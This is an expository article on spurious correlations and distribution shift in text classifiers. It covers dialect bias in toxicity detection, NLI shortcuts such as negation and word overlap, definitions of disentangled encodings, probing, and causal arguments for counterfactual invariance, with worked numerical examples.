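# Disentangled text representations as a defence against spurious correlations and distribution shift

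## Shortcuts in text classifiers and what happens when the data shift

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a passage of text: toxic or harmless for a tweet, positive or negative for a film review. Most current classifiers have two parts. An encoder turns the passage into a vector, typically several hundred numbers long, and this vector is the encoding (or representation) of the text. A classification layer then computes the label from the encoding. In symbols, the encoder computes h = f(x) from the text x, and the layer gives each class a probability

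p(class | x) ∝ exp(Wh + b),

where W holds one weight for each class and each number in h, and b holds one constant per class. The layer sees nothing of the text except h. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use a simple version of this design. Their encoder is DistilBERT, a small language model that already comes trained on general text. They leave it as it is and train only a single linear layer on the 768 numbers it produces. Many developers also adjust the encoder itself to the task, which they call fine-tuning.

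Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all labelled examples and looks for the weights with the lowest average error. A model can lower this error by using any property of the text that helps predict the label in the pooled data, whatever the reason for the connection.

### Spurious correlations and distribution shift

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a thought experiment from image recognition to explain spurious correlations. Most photographs of cows have green pasture in the background, and most photographs of camels have desert. A classifier can reach a low training error by sorting green backgrounds from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The correlation is spurious because we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. For text, let Y be the main label, which the classifier is meant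 to predict, and let Z be an unwanted factor, a property of the text or its author that should not drive the prediction. A spurious correlation is then an association between Z and Y that holds in the training data but is not a reliable basis for prediction elsewhere. Reliability depends on other data, so no statistic from one shuffled dataset can settle whether a correlation is spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling examples from different sources destroys information that could help, because it hides how the correlation varies from source to source.

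A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data people use it on. Text from the shifted data is called out-of-distribution. The most important kind of shift here is correlation shift, in which the association between Z and Y weakens, disappears or reverses.

### Three cases

**Dialect and toxicity.** In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets with toxicity labels. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and found that African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of those in white-aligned English. Some of this bias comes from the labels. When Sap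 and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet in African American English, their average rating of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier that uses dialect will therefore score better on a test set with the same skewed labels.

The pattern extends beyond those two collections. According to the review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found it in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used public toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

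In a well-known collection of IMDB film reviews, dramas tend to get positive reviews and horror films negative ones. A classifier that used only the genre would be right about 73% of the time on reviews of these two genres.

**Negation, word overlap and inference.** In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A standard training set is the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English, from telephone calls to travel guides. For each premise, they asked a crowdworker to write one hypothesis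 that was definitely correct, one that was possibly correct and one that was definitely incorrect. For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" has the neutral hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy".

This procedure left traces in the data, because the quickest way to write a false sentence is often to negate a true one. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction in MNLI. They also trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises it could not perform the task, yet it labelled about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Negation is a poor guide to meaning in general. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*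 (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Don't worry" and "Be calm", which mean much the same thing although only the first contains a negation.

Word overlap is a subtler cue. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, entailment is a good guess. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 such pairs in the MNLI training data for which the guess is correct and only 261 for which it is wrong, so it succeeds 89% of the time. They built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in which it succeeds exactly half the time. HANS has 30,000 pairs, made from templates, and covers three versions of the cue:

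| Version of the cue | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All words of the hypothesis occur in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

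McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, then a leading language model, on MNLI, and it reached 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it was right for 95% to 99% of the pairs where the hypothesis follows, but for only 16%, 4% and 16% of the pairs where it does not, in the order of the table. People who took the same test made about as many mistakes on one kind of pair as on the other. The encoder was probably strong enough for the task, because BERT got nearly everything right once McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to its training data. A larger model did not help by itself. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI, did about equally well on HANS.

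MNLI also shows that a distribution shift need not expose a shortcut. A test can reveal reliance on a cue only if it changes how the cue relates to the label. Williams and colleagues kept five of the ten genres out of the training data and tested on them separately. Their strongest model scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The topics and style differed, but crowdworkers had written the hypotheses under much the same instructions. The classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone also lost less than two points on the new genres.

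### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier must tell positive from negative reviews, and that the training data have these shares:

| | Drama | Horror |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 42.5% | 7.5% |
| Negative | 7.5% | 42.5% |

The shares come from an experiment by Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*. Genre matches the label in 85% of cases, drama with positive and horror with negative. Suppose also that the content of the review, what the writer says about the film, points to the right label 70% of the time, for both positive and negative reviews. Finally, assume that genre and content are independent given the label, so that within the positive reviews, and within the negative ones, content is misleading equally often for dramas and horror films.

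Under that assumption the two pieces of evidence combine by multiplying odds. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. Genre favours the label it points to by 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 to 1, and content favours its label by 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 to 1. If both point to "positive", the odds are 5.67 × 2.33, or about 13 to 1. If the film is a drama and the content is negative, the odds are

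5.67 / 2.33 ≈ 2.43 to 1 in favour of positive,

a probability of 71%. So whenever the two disagree, which happens for 36% of the training reviews, the best guess is the one that genre suggests. Content changes how confident the prediction is and never changes the label. A linear classification layer can represent this rule exactly, since multiplying odds amounts to adding their logarithms, and standard training will approach it given enough data.

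The resulting classifier is right exactly when genre agrees with the label. Call the share of such cases q. Its accuracy is q, while a classifier that uses content alone stays at 70% as long as content remains as informative as before:

| Share of cases where genre agrees with the label (q) | Best combination from training | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (training data) | 85% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
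| 50% (genre uninformative) | 50% | 70% |
| 15% (correlation reversed) | 15% | 70% |

The content-only classifier performs better when q is below 70% and worse when q is above it, trailing by 15 points on data like the training data. Ignoring the cue therefore makes sense only if one expects the correlation to weaken considerably or has another reason, such as fairness between dialects, to keep the cue out of the decision.

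Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse the same design with different numbers. The stable feature is right 75% of the time, and the cue is right 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other. The predictor with the lowest error on the two sets combined always gives the same label as the cue, and it is wrong 90% of the time once the cue has flipped. BERT's accuracy on HANS, averaged over the six parts of the test, is 55%, close to the 50% row of the table.

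The example makes a substantial assumption of independence given the label. Real reviews break it when a word such as "terrifying" is praise for a horror film but a complaint about a drama. The comparison also leaves out a third option. Someone who knew that the correlation had reversed could reverse how they used the cue and score 85% again. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that, under the same kind of independence, a model can relearn how to use the cue from unlabelled text in the new setting, using the stable feature as a guide. A content-only classifier misses that gain, but it requires no data from the new setting.

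### How researchers measure the problem

Average accuracy, the share of correct predictions over a whole test set, can completely hide a shortcut if the test data resemble the training data. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups, one for each combination of Y and Z, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the worked example, the classifier that follows genre is right on all positive drama reviews and all negative horror reviews, and wrong on all others. On data like the training data, its average accuracy is 85% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. The content-only classifier scores 70% on both measures. If a shift changes only the sizes of the groups, average accuracy cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy measured before the shift, but it can if the text within the groups changes too.

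Average accuracy can hide failures on small groups. Splitting MNLI by label and by the presence of negation words gives six groups, the smallest of which, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A model could fail on all of them and lose less than one point of average accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation, rather than on the smallest group. Splitting by Z alone can also hide errors. The classifier that wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English was more accurate overall on that dialect (94%) than on white-aligned English (88%), because most tweets in the collection are labelled "offensive".

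Trained classifiers usually fail less completely than the one in the example. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one to signal positive sentiment and the other negative. Their standard classifier scored 76% on test reviews without an inserted name, 87% when the name matched the label and 57% when it conflicted with the label. The classifier still used the rest of the review, but the name changed many of its predictions.

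These measures concern predictions. To find out what the encoding contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from the encoding while the encoder stays fixed. Leakage is how well the probe recovers the unwanted factor from an encoding meant to exclude it. If Z has two equally common values, 50% accuracy is chance level and means that the probe recovered no information about Z.

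A probe's score depends on the data used to train and test it. If an encoding contained the content signal of the worked example and no trace of genre, a probe could still guess the genre correctly 64% of the time on the training data, because content and genre are both correlated with the label. On data with four equal groups, the same probe would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues therefore train and test their probes on text in which the two factors are uncorrelated. Even then, leakage does not prove that the classifier relies on the leaked factor, since a probe may find dialect in numbers to which the classification layer gives no weight. A low score shows only that this particular probe could not read the factor.

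A classification layer can use only the information in the encoding it receives. Disentangling therefore tries to put what matters for the label in one part of the encoding and the unwanted factor, such as dialect, genre or negation, in another, and connects the layer only to the first part. Another approach is to remove the unwanted factor from an existing encoding. If either works, and what remains still predicts the label in the new setting, the classifier cannot use the unwanted factor as a cue, so a change in how that factor correlates with the label should no longer mislead it.

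## What it means for a text encoding to be disentangled

Connecting a classifier to only one part of an encoding requires an encoding that records different factors in separate parts. Researchers call such an encoding disentangled, but they do not agree on an exact definition. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) calls the field's definitions "quite entangled". The differences matter here because spurious correlations link two factors, and an encoding that fully records two correlated factors fails one popular definition.

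Suppose the encoding h splits into two parts: h_Y, meant for the main label, and h_Z, meant for the unwanted factor. In the worked example of film reviews, h_Y should record the sentiment and h_Z the genre.

### Four definitions

The least demanding definition is that each part predicts its own factor. A developer can train for this by minimising the sum of two errors, one for predicting Y from h_Y and one for predicting Z from h_Z. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, call a part sufficient if, once the part is known, the text adds no information about the factor. Two complete copies of the same encoding would satisfy this definition, so h_Y can still contain information about genre.

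A stricter definition adds that the two parts share no information. The measure is mutual information:

I(h_Y; h_Z) = Σ p(u, v) log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a value u of h_Y and a value v of h_Z. The fraction compares how often the two values occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Mutual information is zero exactly when the parts are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to the other. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit.

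Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, replace this with independence once the factors are given. Conditional mutual information is the mutual information within each group of texts that have the same value of Y, averaged over the groups:

I(h_Y; h_Z | Y) = Σ p(y) I(h_Y; h_Z | Y = y).

Funke and colleagues require both I(h_Y; h_Z | Y) and I(h_Y; h_Z | Z) to be zero. They illustrate this with the link between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which mostly disappears among countries of equal wealth. For the reviews, this means that h_Z gives no information about h_Y within the positive reviews, the negative reviews, the reviews of dramas or the reviews of horror films.

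Almudévar and Ortega compare h_Y directly with the other factor, Z, and require I(h_Y; Z | Y) = 0. They also define a stronger property, minimality, under which h_Y carries no information about the text beyond Y. This is a severe restriction when the label has only two values, because h_Y could not encode even how strongly the reviewer felt.

The remaining definition concerns changes to the text. Let x(y, z) be a text with label y and unwanted factor z, and let x(y, z′) be its counterpart with a different unwanted factor. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, call the encoder consistent if

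E ‖ h_Y(x(y, z)) − h_Y(x(y, z′)) ‖² = 0,

that is, if h_Y stays the same whenever only Z changes. They call the converse property, that h_Z stays the same when only Y changes, restrictiveness, and they show that neither implies the other. A classifier that reads only h_Y needs just the first, because traces of sentiment in h_Z cannot affect it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) applies the same idea to the classifier's output. A prediction is counterfactually invariant if it would have stayed the same had Z been different and all else equal. A consistent h_Y guarantees this, but a classifier can also achieve it by giving no weight to the parts of h_Y that change.

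Three simple encodings show how the definitions differ. Take the training reviews of the worked example, in which genre matches sentiment 85% of the time, and suppose that an encoder could recognise both without error:

| What the encoding records | Each part predicts its factor | Shared information | Shared information given Y | h_Y changes with genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and genre in both parts | Yes | 1.61 bits | 0.61 bits | Yes |
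| Sentiment in h_Y, genre in h_Z | Yes | 0.39 bits | 0 | No |
| Nothing in either part | No | 0 | 0 | No |

The encoding in the middle row is the proposal's goal, and it fails the independence test. The empty encoding passes every test except prediction, so the other definitions are useful only when combined with prediction.

### Why independence is the wrong requirement for correlated factors

Funke and colleagues prove in general that if two factors share information, parts of the encoding that share none cannot both determine their factors. This is because if h_Y determines the sentiment and h_Z determines the genre, h_Y and h_Z must share at least as much information as sentiment and genre do, which is 0.39 bits here.

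Requiring independence can greatly reduce accuracy on the training data. If h_Z records the genre exactly, any classifier that reads h_Y must predict "positive" equally often for both genres. But 85% of the dramas have positive reviews and only 15% of the horror films do. Whatever share of reviews the classifier labels positive, its error rates in the two genres add up to at least 70%, so it gets at most 65% of the training reviews right, even if the encoder can identify the sentiment of every review. The content-only classifier, which still worked after the shift in the worked example, also violates independence, because its content signal is correlated with the label, which is correlated with the genre.

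Earlier work had shown that standard disentanglement methods can fail on correlated data. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on artificial images whose factors they could control. The models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. A penalty during training pushed these numbers towards independence. When they strongly correlated an object's size with the viewing angle, the models tended to mix the two. A score for how hard the pair was to separate rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at 0.09. In two other image collections the effect was much smaller (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16).

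Träuble and colleagues use foot length and body height to explain why models mix correlated factors. A model that stores the two separately and assumes they are independent will generate many tall people with tiny feet, so it fits real data less well than a model that stores a general "size". The researchers prove that, under this assumption, a disentangled model can never reach the best fit when the factors are correlated.

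Some supervision helped. With 100 labelled images, a correction applied after training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect separation. Without labels or further assumptions, no method can guarantee disentanglement, even for independent factors. A more recent image method does not require the factors to be independent. According to *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), its score on a common disentanglement measure fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when the researchers correlated up to three pairs of factors.

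### A linear example

Funke and colleagues show that full labels alone do not solve the problem. In their example, two factors s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and 0 in the test data. The model receives a noisy measurement of each, x₁ = s₁ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂, and estimates both factors by multiplying the measurements by a 2 × 2 matrix. All the variables are Gaussian, so the best matrix for each objective can be calculated exactly. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, and its results correspond to noise with a tenth of each factor's variance, so the factors' variance would be 0.1.

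The table shows the share of the factors' variance that the estimates explain. Since the matrices are symmetric, the first row is enough to describe each matrix. The last two columns apply that row to two pairs of measurements, one that fits the training correlation and one that contradicts it.

| Objective | Estimate of s₁ | Training | Test | Measurements (1, 1) | Measurements (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
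| Prediction error only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| With independent parts | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| With conditionally independent parts | x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% | 1 | 1 |

If training minimises only prediction error, the estimate of s₁ depends partly on x₂, the measurement of s₂. This helps on the training data, where the factors are correlated and x₂ therefore provides extra information about s₁ when x₁ is noisy. But it also pulls the two estimates towards each other, which makes them less accurate once the factors are unrelated. If the correlation reversed to −0.8, the same matrix would explain only about 83% of the variance.

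If the estimates must be independent, the matrix has to estimate each factor by subtracting part of the other factor's measurement from its own, because the factors are correlated. It then underestimates s₁ when the measurements agree, as they usually do in training, and overestimates it when they disagree. The estimates are poor even on the training data, and they become correlated after the shift, with a correlation of about −0.73 on the test data.

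Conditional independence reduces the matrix to the identity, so each estimate uses only its own measurement. Explained variance falls by one percentage point in training but rises by more than three in the test. (The figure of 90.9% includes a final scaling by about 0.91 to allow for noise; without it, the identity would explain 90.0%.) The calculation no longer uses the correlation between s₁ and s₂, so changes in that correlation cannot affect the estimates.

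The example favours the method because the two measurements are already separate and the constraint holds exactly, whereas a text encoder has to find the separation first. Funke and colleagues' other tests used synthetic data points and images, not text. In one, they trained classifiers on photographs of faces in which most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. The ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the rare non-smiling men, and the conditionally independent version 25%, but errors on the common combinations rose from 4–5% to 9%.

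Conditional independence doesn't help if the correlation is perfect. If every drama had a positive review and every horror film a negative one, fixing the sentiment would also fix the genre, and an h_Y that recorded only genre would pass the test. The test therefore depends on the rare combinations, such as positive reviews of horror films.

For a similar reason, scores computed on correlated data can overstate how disentangled an encoding is. Almudévar and Ortega measure minimality as the share of a part's information that concerns its own factor. In their example, a part meant for the shape of fruit that also records colour still scores well if banana-shaped fruit is nearly always yellow, and they consider this correct. Someone who expects the correlation to break has reason to compute such scores on uncorrelated data, as Zhang and colleagues do with their probes. Funke and colleagues use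 accuracy after a correlation shift as their main measure of disentanglement.

### Readable information and used information

These definitions describe what an encoding contains, but a classifier may ignore much of that. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on only those MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet a probe could tell past from present in other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and encoders trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs did about as well. Much of the information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. These encoders were simpler than BERT, but BERT also starts from general training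 on text, so there is little reason to expect it to discard what a task does not need.

A direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove it from the encoding and see whether the predictions change. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites research that did this and found no correlation between how well a probe detects a property and how important that property is for the task.

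Whether an attribute can be predicted from an encoding also depends on the probe. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the encoding's numbers, as a linear classification layer does, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. Suppose that an encoding consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the film is a horror film exactly when the signs differ. A small neural network can learn this rule and always identify the genre. No straight line separates the two genres, and the best one gets three of the four sign combinations right. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, learns weights of zero and gives every film a probability of 50%. So even when a linear probe can't predict the genre from an encoding, a classifier with another layer may be able to.

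Yet much of a powerful probe's success may come from what the probe itself learns rather than from the encoding. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes an experiment by Voita and Titov in which a probe scored 97.5% on a real linguistic property and 91.9% on labels assigned to words at random. Describing the labels with the probe's help took 85 kilobits of data for the real property and 470 for the random labels, a far larger difference.

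Many methods for text assume that encodings represent concepts linearly. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that a single linear subspace, a set of directions within the encoding, contains all the information about a concept. If so, the concept can be separated from everything else by splitting the encoding into that subspace and the directions at right angles to it.

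Storing concepts separately in an encoding still does not ensure that they affect the output separately. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar that let them set voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then extracted features from two language models, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which re-express an encoding as a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. Most features carried information about only one concept. But when the researchers raised the feature most closely tied to a concept to five times its normal maximum, other concepts changed too. On average, the effect on the intended concept was smaller than the combined effect on the others. This is evidence against assuming separate effects, although so large an increase may take a model outside its normal range, and the test alters the encoding, whereas Shu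 and colleagues alter the input.

### Hard cases from language

The change-based definition seems closest to what a developer wants, but it assumes that someone can change one factor without changing the rest. This is often easy with images, because an object can move to the left without becoming larger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear which factors allow this in text. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) notes that theories of disentanglement commonly assume that every factor can vary freely whatever the values of the others.

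Changing a sentence's voice with all else equal can mean two things, depending on whether "all else" includes word order or meaning. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor was paid by the doctor" describe the same event, so the part of an encoding that represents meaning should be the same for both, but the two nouns have swapped places. Changing the verb form while keeping the nouns in place gives "The doctor was paid by the actor", which describes a different event. Some sentences, such as "The artist slept", have no passive. Others have no unique counterpart in the other voice. For example, "The actor was paid" leaves out who paid, so writing an active version requires naming or inventing someone.

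*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) calls two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined, as with gender and language for the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an attribute as linearly represented if moving the encoding in the attribute's direction makes that attribute more likely and leaves causally separable attributes unchanged. The definition does not restrict what happens to concepts that are not separable, and voice and content are separable only for some sentences.

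Dialect is harder, because dialect words also carry meaning. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly. Replacing "be" with "is" produces standard English but changes the claim, and a faithful version would need a word such as "usually". A word can also be an insult in one community and a friendly form of address in another. To judge toxicity correctly, the encoder then has to use the dialect to work out what the writer meant, but leave the dialect itself out of h_Y. It cannot do this for a short tweet that gives no sign of its dialect. Such a tweet violates Shu and colleagues' assumption that the observation always reveals every factor exactly.

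Two definitions that agreed in the table of encodings can disagree when the attribute is dialect. Suppose that speakers of two dialects tend to write about different topics, and that h_Y records the topic. A faithful translation into the other dialect keeps the topic, so h_Y does not change. But among harmless tweets, the topic still helps predict the dialect, so conditional independence fails. A developer who wants the same message to be treated equally in either dialect only needs h_Y to stay the same under translation. A developer who worries that the classifier will treat a community's usual topics as a sign of toxicity has reason to want conditional independence too, at the risk of discarding topics that help identify real abuse.

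Genre may be the least separable of these factors. Grunenwald and colleagues could insert an actor's name into a review without changing any other word. Nobody can turn a review of a drama into a review of a horror film this way, because the plot, the characters and the reasons for praise change with the genre. Developers have to rely on the definitions that use observed frequencies for such a factor, which require labelled examples of the rare combinations.

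## The argument that separation makes a classifier robust

The case for keeping an unwanted factor Z away from the classification layer is an argument with four premises:

1. The text has a part that Z does not affect.
2. The relation between that part and the label Y stays the same across the shifts in question.
3. An encoder can isolate that part using training data in which Y and Z are correlated.
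4. The classifier reads only that part.

If all four hold, the classifier's performance does not depend on how Y and Z are correlated. Zhang and colleagues write that if changes in syntax do not affect how meaning is encoded, one can hope for models that are less sensitive to incidental correlations between syntax and meaning.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give a short proof of the conclusion for shifts that change only how often each value of Z occurs with each label. A classifier's expected loss is a weighted average over groups:

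R = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P(z | y) R(y, z),

where R(y, z) is the expected loss on texts with label y and unwanted factor z. The shift changes only the weights P(z | y). If the prediction is independent of Z given Y, the loss for each label is the same at every value of Z, so the weights make no difference. This is why the content-only classifier in the film review example keeps its 70% accuracy whatever the mix of groups.

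The proof assumes that the losses R(y, z) stay the same after the shift and that training has produced a classifier with the required independence. Makar and D'Amour also assume that the training data contain every combination of Y and Z that will occur later.

Developers can build the fourth premise into a model's architecture. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. The method splits the encoding into one part for what causes people to prefer an answer and a second part for attributes such as length. The layer that computes the score receives only the first part. Another small network learns to predict people's preferences from the second part, and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. This keeps useful information out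 of the second part, but it does not directly keep length out of the first. Only a general penalty on the amount of information in the first part discourages length from being encoded there. Restricting the layer's input therefore does not establish the third premise. The restriction is still necessary, because a classifier that receives the whole of a perfectly separated encoding may use the part that holds Z.

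### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues make the argument precise in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. In their notation, X(z) is the text as it would have been with the unwanted factor set to z, and counterfactual invariance of a predictor f means that

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. They then divide the text into three parts according to how each is causally connected to Y and Z. The table gives the parts plain names and illustrates them with two tasks. In one, Y is the number of "helpful" votes for a product review and Z is the review's sentiment. In the other, Y is the star rating that goes with a film review and Z is the genre.

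| Part of the text | Causal connections | Helpful votes | Star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-free part | Not affected by Z | The topic | General praise or criticism |
| Y-free part | No causal connection to Y | Positive or negative words that do not influence readers' votes | The names of genre actors |
| Mixed part | Connected to both | Extra detail that an enthusiastic reviewer adds | Praise that only suits horror films |

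The parts are properties one could compute from the text, not necessarily separate words. Veitch and colleagues prove that if Z is discrete, the text has a Z-free part such that a predictor is invariant to Z exactly when it depends only on that part.

The two tasks differ in the direction of cause and effect. Readers vote after reading a review, so the text causes the label, and researchers call this prediction in the causal direction. A film reviewer has an opinion first and then writes the text, so the label causes the text, and the prediction is anti-causal. With arrows from causes to effects, the two graphs are:

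- Causal: Z-free part → Y ← mixed part ← Z
- Anti-causal: Z-free part ← Y → mixed part ← Z

In both graphs Z also affects the Y-free part, and Y and Z may be associated for reasons outside the text. One reason is confounding, in which a common cause influences both. For instance, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and readers of book reviews may be quicker to vote. Another is selection, in which Y and Z both influence whether a text enters the dataset. If a dataset only includes films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will be associated with high ratings in the data even if it isn't in general. Grunenwald and colleagues later built test shortcuts of both kinds to study invariant risk minimisation, a method that compares several training sources. Veitch and colleagues' approach needs only one source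 but requires a label for Z on each training text.

### What invariance implies about the predictions

Nobody observes the same review written about a different genre by the same person in the same mood. Counterfactual invariance is therefore impossible to check directly in ordinary data. But the graphs imply that an invariant prediction must be statistically independent of Z in one of two ways, and this can be measured. Theorem 3.2 of the paper covers three cases:

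| Direction | Source of the association between Y and Z | An invariant prediction is independent of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | Among texts with the same label |
| Causal | Possibly confounding, but no selection | Over all texts |
| Causal | Possibly selection, but no confounding | Among texts with the same label |

The last case also requires the association to be "purely spurious", which means that once Z and the Z-free part of the text are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y.

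In the anti-causal case, general praise is more common in reviews of dramas only because dramas have more positive reviews. Among reviews with the same rating, such praise is equally common in both genres. The same reasoning applies to selection in the causal direction, where the Z-free part is associated with Z only through the label.

When the text causes the label, confounding can make separation the wrong condition to enforce. Suppose that a review gets one vote if it is informative and another if it is about a book. Suppose also that informative reviews are equally common for books and clothing, and that all book reviews are positive and all clothing reviews negative. A predictor that uses only informativeness is then independent of sentiment over all reviews. But among the reviews with exactly one vote, the informative ones are all negative (clothing) and the uninformative ones are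 all positive (books). Separation requires independence among reviews with the same number of votes, so enforcing it would penalise the predictor we want.

In fairness research, where Z is a protected attribute such as race, independence over all texts is called demographic parity, and independence given the label is called equalized odds. The content-only classifier of the worked example violates demographic parity because it labels 64% of drama reviews positive but 36% of horror reviews. It satisfies equalized odds because in both genres it labels 70% of the positive reviews and 30% of the negative reviews as positive. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat counterfactual fairness, which is counterfactual invariance for a protected attribute, as the basic notion and use the causal structure to choose which of the two criteria to enforce. They leave open whether that would be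 ethically sound.

### What invariance guarantees after a shift

The second premise requires a stable relation between the Z-free part and the label. Veitch and colleagues call two distributions causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same share of each label, and differ only in the confounder or in how texts were selected. Consider the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. Theorem 4.2 guarantees that it also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on every causally compatible distribution, if the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) and one of these conditions holds:

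- The task is anti-causal.
- The task is causal without confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The task is causal without selection, the association is purely spurious, and the Z-free part and the confounder have separate effects on Y that add up.

The proof for the anti-causal case is short. The best invariant prediction is the expected label given the Z-free part, and Bayes' rule gives

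P(Y | Z-free part) ∝ P(Z-free part | Y) × P(Y).

Neither factor on the right changes, because the share of each label is fixed by assumption and reviewers with a given opinion express it the same way as before.

The third condition rules out interactions. If readers of book reviews voted for detail and readers of clothing reviews voted for brevity, the relation between detail and votes would depend on the mix of products. A classifier trained mostly on book reviews would learn the wrong relation for a site that mostly sells clothing, even if it ignored sentiment completely.

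The guarantee compares invariant predictors only with each other. Theorem 4.4 concerns whether some other predictor could do better in the worst case, and in general one could. Veitch and colleagues give an example with binary Y and Z in which the whole text is a single mixed feature that is present only when both equal 1. In film reviews, this would be a phrase that appears in every positive review of a horror film and nowhere else, with no other information in the text. An invariant classifier must ignore the phrase, because the phrase would disappear if the film were a drama. If half the reviews are positive, this classifier is right 50% of the time. A classifier that predicts "positive" when the phrase appears and "negative" otherwise is right on all negative reviews and on every positive horror review, so it never does worse than the invariant classifier. Its accuracy is 57.5% if 15%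 of the positive reviews are about horror films, and 92.5% if 85% are.

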